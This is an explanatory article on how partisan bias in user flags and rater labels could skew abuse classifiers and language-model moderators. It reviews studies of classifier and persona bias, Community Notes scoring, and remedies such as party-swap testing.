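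### When the skew would not reach the classifier

Moderator review would keep flaggers' bias out of the labels if it included unflagged comments. Moderators could read everything, as they do at the *Rheinische Post*, or judge a random sample. If they reviewed only flagged comments, the labels would still cover 50.3% of the abuse of Republicans and 44.0% of the abuse of Democrats. Even a full review helps only if the moderators are even-handed.

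Showing raters attacks on both sides may reduce the bias in their labels. At the flag rates Enock and colleagues found with a mixed feed, five raters from one side would label as abusive 69% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 62% of the abuse aimed at the other. That gap of about 7 points is much smaller than the 24-point gap for the five Republicans, although the topic and the participants also differed.

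Combining data from sites with opposite political leanings could also reduce the skew, because opposite biases of equal strength would cancel out. The sites would have to contribute similar amounts of data on similar kinds of abuse. Otherwise the classifier could learn one site's bias for some insults and the other site's bias for the rest.

A classifier that could not tell which side a comment attacked could not treat the two sides differently. Engineers could replace party names with a neutral word before training, so that the vermin comment had the same text whichever party it attacked. With an even mixture of readers, both versions would then score about 47%. But people insult Democrats and Republicans in different words, and a classifier could still learn the skew from those words. For example, "lefties" would reveal which side was under attack in most real discussions.

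## Have trained classifiers and language models shown such a skew?

Researchers have found political skews in both trained classifiers and language models, but none clearly comes from partisan flagging. No study appears to have trained classifiers on Democrats' and Republicans' judgements of abuse aimed at each party. The claim that biased flags produce a biased classifier is therefore inferred from flagging experiments, calculation and studies of related biases.

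### Harmless tweets from the left and the right

Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) ran the closest early test in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*. They started with 15,567 German tweets that earlier researchers had labelled offensive or not offensive. They kept the 5,147 offensive tweets and replaced the other 10,420 with tweets from a radical left-wing network, a radical right-wing network or a politically neutral sample. They then trained classifiers on each version.

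The researchers found the two networks by choosing seven Twitter accounts on each side, including politicians, youth organisations and extremist groups. They collected tweets from people who had retweeted at least four of the seven, and from other accounts those people often retweeted. The three sets of new tweets covered the same mix of topics as the ones they replaced.

The researchers labelled all the new tweets "not offensive" without checking whether they were harmless. They assumed that members of a network would have reported any tweet they found hateful and that Twitter would have deleted it. An engineer who treats every unflagged comment as acceptable makes the same weak assumption.

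The researchers compared the classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of tweets marked offensive that really are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive tweets that the classifier catches).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 scores were 84.8% for the neutral data, 83.1% for the left-wing data and 78.7% for the right-wing data. For comparison, a classifier with 90% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of about 85%, which would fall to about 79% if its recall fell to 70%. Right-wing tweets lowered the score relative to neutral ones even when they made up only a third of the harmless examples, while left-wing tweets made a clear difference only when they made up all of the harmless examples.

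This doesn't establish that right-wing data is worse for a classifier. Wich and colleagues point out that the offensive tweets may have included more hate speech from the right, which would be harder to distinguish from other right-wing tweets. The classifiers were also tested on different data, because the harmless tweets in each test came from the same source as those in the training data. The right-wing classifier may have learned to overlook offensive language, or its test may have been harder.

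One example shows how a classifier could learn to overlook an insult. A tweet in the offensive set said that of course all *Gutmenschen* say yes, because they know it won't happen. The word means "do-gooders", and those who use it to disparage their opponents are mostly on the radical right. The classifier trained on right-wing tweets gave this one a 9% chance of being offensive, compared with 54% from the left-wing classifier and 53% from the neutral one. *Gutmensch* and related words appeared 54 times in the right-wing data, 38 in the left-wing data and 39 in the neutral data. The right-wing classifier had seen more "harmless" tweets that used the insult, so it gave the word less weight.

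The left-wing classifier made the opposite mistake with a harmless tweet, which said that Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, would have been history long ago if people could elect the chancellor directly. The left-wing classifier gave the tweet a 96% chance of being offensive, compared with 35% from the neutral classifier and 10% from the right-wing one. The German word for "chancellor" never appeared in the harmless left-wing tweets, so the classifier associated it with offensive ones. The researchers picked both examples at random from the classifiers' errors, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

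The *Gutmenschen* example resembles what ingroup bias in flagging could do, since an insult that one side uses against the other passes as acceptable. But the study did not have left-wing and right-wing people judge the same tweets. Its datasets differed in who *wrote* the harmless examples, and a difference in vocabulary can mislead a classifier even if every label is correct. The study therefore shows that politically one-sided data can harm a classifier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of partisan flags.

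### Classifiers trained on men's and women's labels

To isolate the effect of labels, researchers have to keep the comments the same and change the raters. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, did this by comparing men's and women's ratings. They used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten paid workers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mixture. They then tested how many toxic comments each kind caught, first taking men's ratings as correct and then women's.

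| Classifiers trained on | Caught, by men's ratings | Caught, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Whether men or women supplied the training labels made a difference of only one percentage point. Both kinds of classifier matched women's judgements less well than men's, by four points. Binns and colleagues describe this gap as a higher rate of false positives, but the figures measure toxic comments that the classifiers missed. The classifiers cleared acceptable comments at similar rates whether men's or women's ratings were taken as correct.

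Classifiers trained on women's ratings also did worse on women's ratings than on men's, so a male bias in the training labels can't explain the four-point gap. Noise in the women's ratings is a more likely reason. The dataset had about half as many women as men, so the average for women often depended on very few people. Women also agreed with each other slightly less than men did.

This result is only weak evidence against a partisan skew. Women rated comments slightly less toxic on average, but the study did not test whether men and women disagreed more about attacks on particular groups. Ingroup bias depends on the target of a comment, whereas a classifier trained on labels from raters who are a little more lenient about everything will give slightly lower scores to everything.

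Raters' age, education and first language may matter more than their gender. Wich and colleagues cite a study that found classifier biases linked to those three traits but could not confirm a gender bias.

### The same labels, but different reading

A classifier can also acquire a political skew from unlabelled text. Engineers often start with a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary writing, then train it further on labelled comments. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether the politics of that earlier writing affects the finished classifier.

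The researchers took copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained each one further on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, after using a classifier to remove potentially hateful content. They then trained all the copies on the same labelled examples of hate speech.

The classifiers' overall balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to hateful and acceptable posts, was between 88.3% and 88.8%. The scores varied more when the researchers separated the hate speech by target. The table shows four of the ten target groups.

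| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

Classifiers with left-leaning training were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those with right-leaning training were slightly better at detecting hate speech against white people. The differences were mostly one or two points, and the pattern has exceptions. Feng and colleagues say that right-leaning models tended to do better on hate speech against men, but the right-leaning Reddit model scored lowest of the four for that group (83.7).

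All four classifiers learned from identical labels, so differences in labelling can't explain the results. Removing all partisan bias from the labels could therefore still leave a classifier that protects some groups slightly better than others. However, the study tested attacks on groups such as women and Muslims, not on political parties.

### Language models with a political persona

A modern language model can take on a political viewpoint from a short instruction, without further training. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, used this ability to test whether a model's judgements change with its assigned politics. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, from Meta, and Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. (The numbers give their size in billions of parameters, the internal values that a model learns.)

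The researchers started with 200,000 computer-generated personas, which are short descriptions of people. They asked each model to answer a 62-question political test as each persona, and selected the personas that produced the most extreme answers. The models then judged 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, answering as the selected personas. An existing dataset labelled all of these posts hateful, so a perfectly accurate model would have marked every one as hateful.

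The table shows the share that each model marked as hateful.

| Model | Persona | Attacks on Democrats | Attacks on Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Left | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Right | 49.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Left | 49.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Right | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right | 41.5% | 40.6% |

The two larger models were stricter about attacks on their assigned side. With right-wing personas, Llama-3.1-70B caught 68.0% of the attacks on Republicans but 49.0% of those on Democrats. With left-wing personas, it caught more of the attacks on Democrats. The same reversal appeared for all seven political groups in the study, which also included communists, liberals and conservatives. The smallest model was instead stricter about everything when it had a left-wing persona.

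These results can be put on the same scale as the flagging experiments. Llama-3.1-70B detected an average of 66.5% of attacks on the persona's own side (the mean of 64.9% and 68.0%) and 52.3% of attacks on the other side, a gap of about 14 points. The same calculation gives a gap of about 6 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 1 point for Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike in the flagging experiments, the attacks on each party were different posts, but left and right personas judged the same posts, so any difference in how nasty the two sets were cancels out.

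The human gap in the party experiment was 6.7 points, close to the gap for Qwen2.5-32B and about half the gap for Llama-3.1-70B. The comparison is rough because the personas were politically extreme, while the human participants were ordinary Democrats and Republicans.

Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models are more partisan, but their only direct comparison of size is between two Llama models. The only other text model they tested came from a different family.

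### Why ordinary tests would miss it

The personas had almost no effect on the models' overall accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 examples, which covered hate speech against groups such as women, Muslims and Black people. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy averaged 78.3% across all personas, compared with 78.0% without one. When the researchers grouped the personas into four political types, its accuracy stayed between 77.9% and 78.9%. An engineer who checked only these figures would conclude that the personas were harmless.

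One reason is that this test did not include attacks on political parties. But adding some might not reveal the problem, because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a test contained equal numbers of hateful posts about Democrats and Republicans. At the rates in the table, Llama-3.1-70B would catch 60.2% of them with left-wing personas and 58.5% with right-wing ones. These overall scores differ by less than two points, even though the personas changed the results for each party by 12 to 16 points. To find the skew, the engineer would have to report the results for each party separately.

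The political posts were all hateful, so the experiment can't show whether the personas also made the models mark ordinary criticism of their own side as hateful. In the human experiments, the relative bias was larger for criticism than for abuse.

The personas also show how a model can behave when asked to play a partisan, not how it behaves by default under an ordinary moderation prompt. The result is more directly relevant to dataset builders who use personas to imitate a varied group of human raters, since the imitation could include partisan bias.

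### A broader test in 2026

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested personas on eight newer models of different sizes from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They also varied the wording of the instructions, the order of the answer options and other details, because small changes to the prompt can change a model's apparent politics.

The personas had a large effect on the political test. One Gemma model's economic score, on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), was −2.7 without a persona, 6.9 with a free-market one and −7.4 with a Marxist one. The personas had a much smaller effect on hate speech detection. The assigned ideology, the wording of the persona and the surrounding context each typically moved a model's estimated probability that a post was hateful by 2 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers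 call these effects modest compared with those of the model's size and the group under attack.

The new experiment could not have detected the reversal found in the earlier persona study, so the apparent contradiction between them may not be real. Its targets were ten groups defined by race, religion, gender or sexuality, and none were political parties. The researchers also averaged the effect of personas across all ten groups. If a right-wing persona made a model stricter about attacks on white people and more lenient by the same amount about attacks on Black people, the average would not change. The study is good evidence that a persona doesn't greatly change a model's overall judgements of hate speech. Whether newer models still favour an assigned party remains untested.

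The same study found larger differences between targets when the models had no persona. The researchers measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the eight models, the figure was 69% for posts about LGBTQ+ people and 57% for posts about women. These were different posts, however, and the hate speech against women may have been subtler or harder to label.

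### Audits of models without a persona

Swapping the target within the same sentence removes that problem, as it did in the flagging experiments. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built 958,500 hateful sentences this way, using templates such as "All [group] are a plague on society". They inserted 125 groups, including Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives.

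They gave the sentences to seven systems: one moderation tool each from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models, and Google's Perspective. Each system scored how hateful the sentences were, and the researchers put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores for two of the targets from six of the systems.

| System | Attacks on "woke people" | Attacks on Christians |
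|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation tool | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Identical sentences attacking "woke people" scored from 0.42 to 0.94, depending on the system. OpenAI's tool scored attacks on Christians almost twice as high as attacks on woke people, while Mistral's scored the two about the same.

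The gap in OpenAI's scores may come from the usual rules against hate speech rather than from politics. Those rules usually protect religion but not political opinion, and Fasching and Lelkes tested for hate speech specifically. A system that followed them would score attacks on Christians higher than attacks on a political group, whatever its designers or raters thought of either group. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would avoid this problem, because neither is a protected group. Fasching and Lelkes included both but do not discuss how their scores compare.

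Scores from different systems are also hard to compare, because platforms act on decisions and the same score can lead to different decisions. Judging by the results, Mistral's tool marks a sentence as hateful above a score of about 0.63, and OpenAI's above about 0.40. OpenAI's average of 0.42 for attacks on woke people is therefore close to its cut-off, where small differences in score can change the decision. The general language models had no single cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, marked sentences about Christians as hateful at a lower score than sentences about Asians. An audit that compared only scores, or only decisions, could miss part of a skew.

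Some templates also fit certain targets better than others. Telling people to go back where they came from is a familiar attack on immigrants but an odd one on Republicans, so a system could reasonably give the two versions different scores.

A clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in such an audit would be a fixed skew towards protecting one party rather than ingroup bias, because a model without a persona doesn't belong to either side. The skew could come from partisan labels, the text the model learned from, the company's rules or a view of the two parties that most raters share. An audit can show that a platform has a problem, but tracing it to biased flags would require access to the training data.

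How closely a model agrees with different groups of human raters is another indication of its leanings, but the results depend on the task. On the YouTube comments studied by Weerasooriya and colleagues, existing classifiers agreed slightly more with Republican raters (0.23) than with Democratic ones (0.19). In *Hope vs. Hate*, language models given no examples to learn from agreed more with liberal raters about comments on LGBTQ+ people. Neither result shows how the models treat attacks on the two parties.

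When engineers use a language model to label training data, its bias can also spread to classifiers trained on those labels. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models label seven datasets and then trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers wrongly marked tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive more often than tweets in standard American English. Telling the language models about the dialect made them give the African American English tweets negative labels more often. If a language model rated attacks on one party as less abusive than they were, a classifier trained on its labels could learn the same bias, even if no user had ever flagged a comment.

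All the general language models in these audits are at least a generation old. The newest models may behave differently, so a platform would need to audit the version it uses.

### Classifiers trained on each party's labels

One study, *Hope vs. Hate*, trained separate versions of Llama 3 on labels from Republicans, Democrats and Independents. One person from each group labelled each of 3,750 YouTube comments as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. The resulting models disagreed considerably about comments they had not seen.

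This is the most direct evidence that political differences between raters can carry over into trained models. But each version of the model learned from only one rater's verdict on each comment, so some of the disagreement could reflect differences between individuals. The researchers could measure how much by training two models on labels from different Republicans and checking how often the models disagreed.

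A bigger limitation is that the comments are about LGBTQ+ issues. Republicans and Democrats differ in their views on these issues, so their labels could differ even if neither group protects its own side. The study shows that a model can learn a political group's opinions about a third group, but not whether it would learn to excuse abuse of the opposing party.

A direct test would combine this method with the comments from the party experiment by Enock and colleagues. Democrats and Republicans would label the same abusive comments, with the party names swapped at random. The researchers would train a separate classifier on each side's labels, then test both on pairs of new comments that differed only in the party named.

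If the labels followed the flag rates in the party experiment, only the classifier trained on Republicans' labels would show a clear gap. Ingroup bias would make each classifier favour the party of the people who labelled its data. If both classifiers favoured the same party, the likely cause would be a view of the parties shared by both groups of labellers.

The test would not need an unusually large dataset. With 3,000 abusive comments, half about each party, and one label per comment from each side, the margin of error for the gap in each side's labels would be about 4 points. That is small enough to detect an average bias of 6.7 points, but researchers would need more comments to detect the 3.8-point gap found in the mixed feed. They would also need to include ordinary criticism, to see whether the classifiers learned to remove it when it was aimed at the party whose supporters had labeled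 their training data.

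## What reduces the bias, or keeps it out of the classifier?

Nobody has shown that any remedy removes partisan bias from labels for abuse. Most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as notes on misleading posts or hate speech against women. Even so, moderators can already judge a sample of comments that nobody flagged, and engineers can test the finished classifier on comments that differ only in the party they name.

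### Changing how people judge comments

Showing people attacks on both sides together is the only remedy supported by direct evidence from abuse flagging. In Enock and colleagues' mixed-feed experiment, the gap was about a third as large as in the abortion experiment, where each participant saw attacks on only one target. A platform can't choose which abuse readers come across under an article, but dataset builders choose what raters see, so they could put equal numbers of attacks on each party in every batch.

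For training data, it hardly matters if raters are even-handed only because they want to look fair, as long as the effect lasts. But a paid rater may label comments for weeks, and nobody has tested whether the effect lasts that long.

Clearer rules could also help. A platform could ask people whether a comment threatens or dehumanises anyone, instead of asking what offends them, as the experiments did. Enock and colleagues think guidance could increase flagging, but did not compare different instructions.

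Prompts that increase flagging could slightly reduce the relative bias even if they didn't make readers more even-handed, because the same odds ratio means a smaller relative difference when people flag more. With an odds ratio of 1.31, readers who flag 1% of abuse aimed at the other side would flag abuse aimed at their own side 31% more often. If prompts raised that 1% to 10%, the difference would fall to 27%. But readers would probably flag more criticism too.

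A more direct approach is to hide the target's name, so that a rater who reads "[party] voters are vermin" can't favour either party. No study appears to have tried this with abusive comments, although party names swayed people who coded Austrian manifestos.

When raters can't see which group a comment names, they lose context they sometimes need. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) used HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. Of its 553 sentence templates that name a group, 132 do not exist for all seven groups in the set. Most of the 132 contain slurs that some groups have reclaimed, or words that merely look like slurs, and raters can't judge such sentences without seeing the group.

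Insults to a party's voters depend less on this kind of knowledge, so hiding the name should do less harm there. Raters, like a classifier, could still infer the target from the rest of the wording. Dataset builders could give the masked and unmasked versions to different raters, then closely review the comments that the two groups judge differently.

### Checking flags before they become labels

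A platform can treat a flag as a request for review and let only the reviewer's verdict become a label. Yahoo Answers worked this way, according to *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*. Human inspectors verified each report, and users faced no penalty for a mistaken one. Review removes most of the flags that users mistakenly put on criticism.

Moderators have to review unflagged comments to find abuse that nobody flagged, but sampling them at random is slow. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, judged 1,000 random posts from the social media platform Bluesky and found 2.7% of them unsafe. They also judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not acted on but that closely resembled ones it had labelled as harmful, and found 34.6% of them unsafe.

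Searching near known violations is about 13 times as productive, but it can preserve a skew in the known examples. If most of the known abuse is aimed at Republicans, most of the abuse found near it will be too. Engineers could search again with the party names swapped, and keep a random sample as a check.

Moderators could also review comments without knowing who flagged them, as some users suggested in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024). This would stop them from favouring an ally's report, but they would still see which party the comment attacks.

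Another option is to give more weight to flags from people whose past flags were accurate. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) describes a YouTube programme from 2016 that chose volunteers partly by accuracy and gave their flags priority. Accuracy here means the share of a person's flags that moderators uphold, so using it discourages people from flagging criticism.

Weighting flags by each user's past accuracy does not discourage users from ignoring abuse aimed at the other side, because someone who flags only genuine abuse of their own party has a perfect record. In the headline survey by Martel and colleagues, the more partisan participants were also more accurate, so this weighting could give partisans more influence.

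It could also penalise the people who find the most abuse. In the earlier example of a news article with comments attacking one party, that party's supporter flagged more of the abuse than the other reader, but would score worse on accuracy (56% compared with 81%). A better measure would be the share of confirmed abuse each person flagged among the comments they saw, calculated separately for each party.

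### Combining judgements from both parties

Weerasooriya and colleagues show that recruiting raters by party is feasible. They reserved places for each group and recruited 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. They also published each rater's verdicts, so anyone can recalculate the labels with a different mix of raters.

Each verdict cost 10 cents, so a comment with 20 raters cost about $2. That is affordable for a test set of a few thousand comments but not for a training set of a million. Balancing raters by party also leaves a skew if one party is more biased than the other, so it makes sense to report each party's verdicts separately.

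A stricter rule would label a comment abusive only if both sides agree. The table uses the flag rates from the party experiment, on the assumption that readers decide independently.

| Rule for an abusive label | Abuse of Republicans | Abuse of Democrats | Criticism of Republicans | Criticism of Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader from an even mixture flags it | 50.3% | 44.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
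| One Democrat and one Republican both flag it | 25.0% | 19.3% | 0.03% | 0.001% |

Requiring agreement almost eliminates mistaken labels on criticism. It also protects against a lopsided readership, because a Democrat must still agree, however many Republicans are added. But it misses about half of the abuse that a single reader would catch. The gap between the parties stays at about 6 points, so it is larger than before relative to the amount caught.

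### How Community Notes measures agreement

Community Notes is the best-known system based on agreement between opposing groups. X shows a volunteer's note publicly if enough people "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

The system does not ask volunteers for their politics but infers their viewpoints from how they rate. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method:

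1. Count a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. (A later middle option counts as 0.5.) Leave out notes with fewer than five ratings and people who have rated fewer than ten notes.
2. Find the values that best predict all the ratings with this formula: predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.
3. Call a note helpful if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it is −0.08 or less. Anything in between needs more ratings.
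4. Drop people whose early ratings matched these verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes scored badly. Then repeat the calculation without them.

In the formula, *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ.

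The calculation also penalises large values, and it penalises *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ five times as heavily as viewpoints. It therefore attributes as much of the ratings as possible to shared viewpoints, so a note gets a high *i*ₙ only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful.

Suppose 50 people rate two notes. Forty-five have a viewpoint of 1 and five have a viewpoint of −1. All 45 like note A and none of the five do, so 90% of its ratings are favourable. Thirty-six of the 45 and four of the five like note B, which is 80% of each side. Twitter at first required 84% favourable ratings to show a note, so readers would have seen A and not B.

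This example assumes that *μ* is 0.3 and everyone is equally lenient, and it ignores the penalties. Note A's average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The formula matches this with an *f*ₙ of 0.5 and an *i*ₙ of 0.2, which is too low for the note to be shown. Note B averages 0.8 on both sides, so its *f*ₙ is 0 and its *i*ₙ is 0.5, which is high enough.

### Does it work, and would it work for abuse?

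The method finds notes with wider appeal. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues found that Democrats rated the notes it selected about 3 percentage points more helpful than those selected by simpler methods, and Republicans about 10 points more.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares volunteers' behaviour before and after Twitter adopted the method in February 2022. Volunteers split less cleanly into two camps afterwards (the researchers' measure fell from 0.74 to 0.65), but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Other changes at Twitter may explain some of these results.

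The main drawback is that many notes never get a verdict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and found that only about 12% of those calling a post misleading ever appeared publicly. Around the 2024 US presidential election, the share was 6.9% for notes about the election and 14.7% for all notes, while it was 39% for notes about scams. Insults to a party's voters are probably more like election posts than scams, so a similar rule would leave many of them undecided.

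Some of this loss comes from letting people choose what to rate. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When every rater judged every note, the system withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it withheld over 40% in every scenario. When raters preferred notes from their own side, the system withheld more helpful notes, and a larger share of the notes it showed were unhelpful. A small minority of dishonest raters could also block helpful notes. Dataset builders can avoid part of the problem by assigning comments to raters from both sides.

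Another weakness is that the method places everyone on a single scale of opinion. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still did so in 2026, to avoid reading too much into limited data. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that a single scale can marginalise minorities where a society has several divisions. If Democrats and Republicans both tolerated insults to some small group, their agreement would not protect that group.

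No platform or researcher appears to have used this method to label abuse. X and Meta apply it to misleading posts. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) applies the idea to replies that correct misinformation, and deliberately does not address what to remove.

Adapting it would be simple in principle. Raters would say whether a comment breaks a rule, and *i*ₙ would measure how far both sides agree that it does. The important choice is how to handle undecided comments. An undecided note stays hidden, but an undecided comment would stay up and might be wrongly labelled "acceptable". Moderators should review these comments, or engineers should leave them out of the training data.

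### Correcting for each party's flag rate

Engineers who already have skewed labels can correct for them if they know how large the skew is. Let *s* be the classifier's score for a comment about one party, *h* the share of abuse of that party that readers flag, and *f* the share of acceptable comments about it that they flag. Rearranging the earlier formula for label errors gives:

chance that the comment is abusive = (*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

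For example, two comments might each score 0.40 when an even mixture of readers does the flagging. If the comment is about Republicans, the chance that it is abusive is (0.40 − 0.023) / (0.503 − 0.023), or 79%. If it is about Democrats, the chance is (0.40 − 0.003) / (0.440 − 0.003), or 91%. The platform could then apply one cut-off to the corrected figures.

*h* and *f* are difficult to find because they can't be estimated from the flags. Moderators have to judge comments whether or not anyone flagged them. To measure a 6-point gap to within 3 points, they would need about 2,100 abusive comments about each party.

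Correcting a classifier's scores with flagging rates measured elsewhere can create a bias that wasn't there before. Suppose readers on another site flag 47% of abusive comments about each party, and engineers correct the scores with the rates from the party experiment. Comments that are certainly abusive would then get corrected scores of 93% if they were about Republicans and 107% if they were about Democrats. Rates also differ between mild insults and threats, so one pair of figures per party is only an approximation.

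### Choosing whose judgement counts

Engineers can train a model to predict how each rater would judge a comment, instead of merging the raters' verdicts into one label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposes that the operator then choose a jury, such as six Democrats and six Republicans, whose verdicts the model predicts and combines. A majority vote among whoever happened to label the data also favours some people's judgement, but with a jury the choice is explicit and the operator can change it.

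The flag rates from the party experiment show how much the choice could matter. The table gives the average share of jurors who would call a comment abusive, assuming the model predicts their judgments perfectly.

| Jury | Abuse of Republicans | Abuse of Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Democrats, half Republicans | 50.3% | 44.0% | 6.3 |
| Only the party under attack | 54.9% | 46.1% | 8.8 |
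| Only the other party | 45.6% | 41.8% | 3.8 |
| Only Democrats | 45.6% | 46.1% | −0.5 |

The jury with the smallest gap is all Democrats, and a platform could not easily defend that to Republicans. A balanced jury is easier to justify, but its verdicts would still need correcting.

Predicting individuals' ratings also takes a lot of data about each person. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) used a dataset in which each person had rated only 20 sentences. Few people would have rated enough attacks on each party to reveal a bias, so a model would have to rely on data from similar raters. Language models simulating partisans are a risky substitute for real jurors, because some showed large biases themselves.

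### Testing a classifier by swapping the party

However engineers handle the labels, they can test the classifier for bias by giving it pairs of comments that differ only in the party named. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran this kind of test on four language models, using 421 templates and seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants.

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) similarly swaps group names to test commercial moderation services. No published test of a deployed classifier appears to compare results for Democrats and Republicans.

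For two parties, the measure that Wang and Song used reduces to a simple difference:

skew = share of abusive comments missed when they name Democrats − share missed when they name Republicans

For critical comments, the same calculation uses the share that the classifier wrongly removes. Here is a small version of the test, with invented scores and a cut-off of 0.50.

| Comment | Correct decision | Score, Republicans | Score, Democrats | Error |
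|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Party] voters are parasites and someone should run them out of town. | Remove | 0.91 | 0.88 | None |
| Somebody should put every [party] canvasser in hospital. | Remove | 0.95 | 0.94 | None |
| [Party] supporters are vermin. | Remove | 0.62 | 0.47 | Misses abuse of Democrats |
| [Party] voters never read past the headline. | Keep | 0.22 | 0.12 | None |
| [Party] politicians have no plan for housing. | Keep | 0.04 | 0.03 | None |
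| [Party] voters aren't very bright. | Keep | 0.53 | 0.41 | Removes criticism of Republicans |

The average scores for abuse differ by only 0.06, but the classifier misses one of three abusive comments about Democrats and none about Republicans. The test should therefore compare both the scores and the decisions made at the cut-off in use.

A real test needs many more pairs. A reasonable standard would be 2,000 abusive and 2,000 critical pairs, with two conditions for a pass:

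- **Abuse:** the 95% confidence interval for the difference in missed abuse lies entirely between −2 and 2 points.
- **Criticism:** the interval for the difference in wrongly removed criticism lies entirely between −1 and 1 point.

The limit is tighter for criticism because there is usually more criticism than abuse. If the classifier gave different verdicts on 5% of the abusive pairs, the margin of error would be about 1 point, and a classifier without a skew would pass the condition for abuse about 96% of the time. The limits are a matter of judgement, but 2 points is well below the 6.7-point gap among people in the party experiment.

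Biased labels can't easily distort this test, because the classifier should normally make the same decision about both versions of a comment, even if raters disagree about whether it is abusive.

Swapping names can't cover every insult, because people use different words to insult each party. Engineers should also add real comments with terms such as "lefties" and match them for severity using ratings from people in both parties, although this part of the test again depends on human judgement.

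### Giving a language model the rules

A language model can moderate comments by applying a written policy instead of learning from flags, so biased flags don't directly affect its training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and the operator can change the policy without retraining the model, as *AdaGuard* (2026) explains.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this approach with Bluesky's policy. On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. It found about two-thirds of the unsafe posts, and just over half of the posts it flagged were unsafe. These scores are imprecise because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe. Giving the model past decisions as examples instead of the policy produced almost the same score (0.59) at about three times the cost.

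Adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But models still applied the same policy differently. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 often accepted posts that Google's Gemma 4 classified as rude, and the two models cited different rules when they disagreed. Many insults to a party's voters are the kind of post on which they disagreed.

A written rule doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Wang and Song gave their models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but this did not reduce the models' errors on women. One model also missed more hate against immigrants, whom the definition did not mention. A policy that lists only protected groups could lead a model to overlook abuse of a party's supporters, so the operator should write a separate rule against threats and dehumanising language, whoever the target is.

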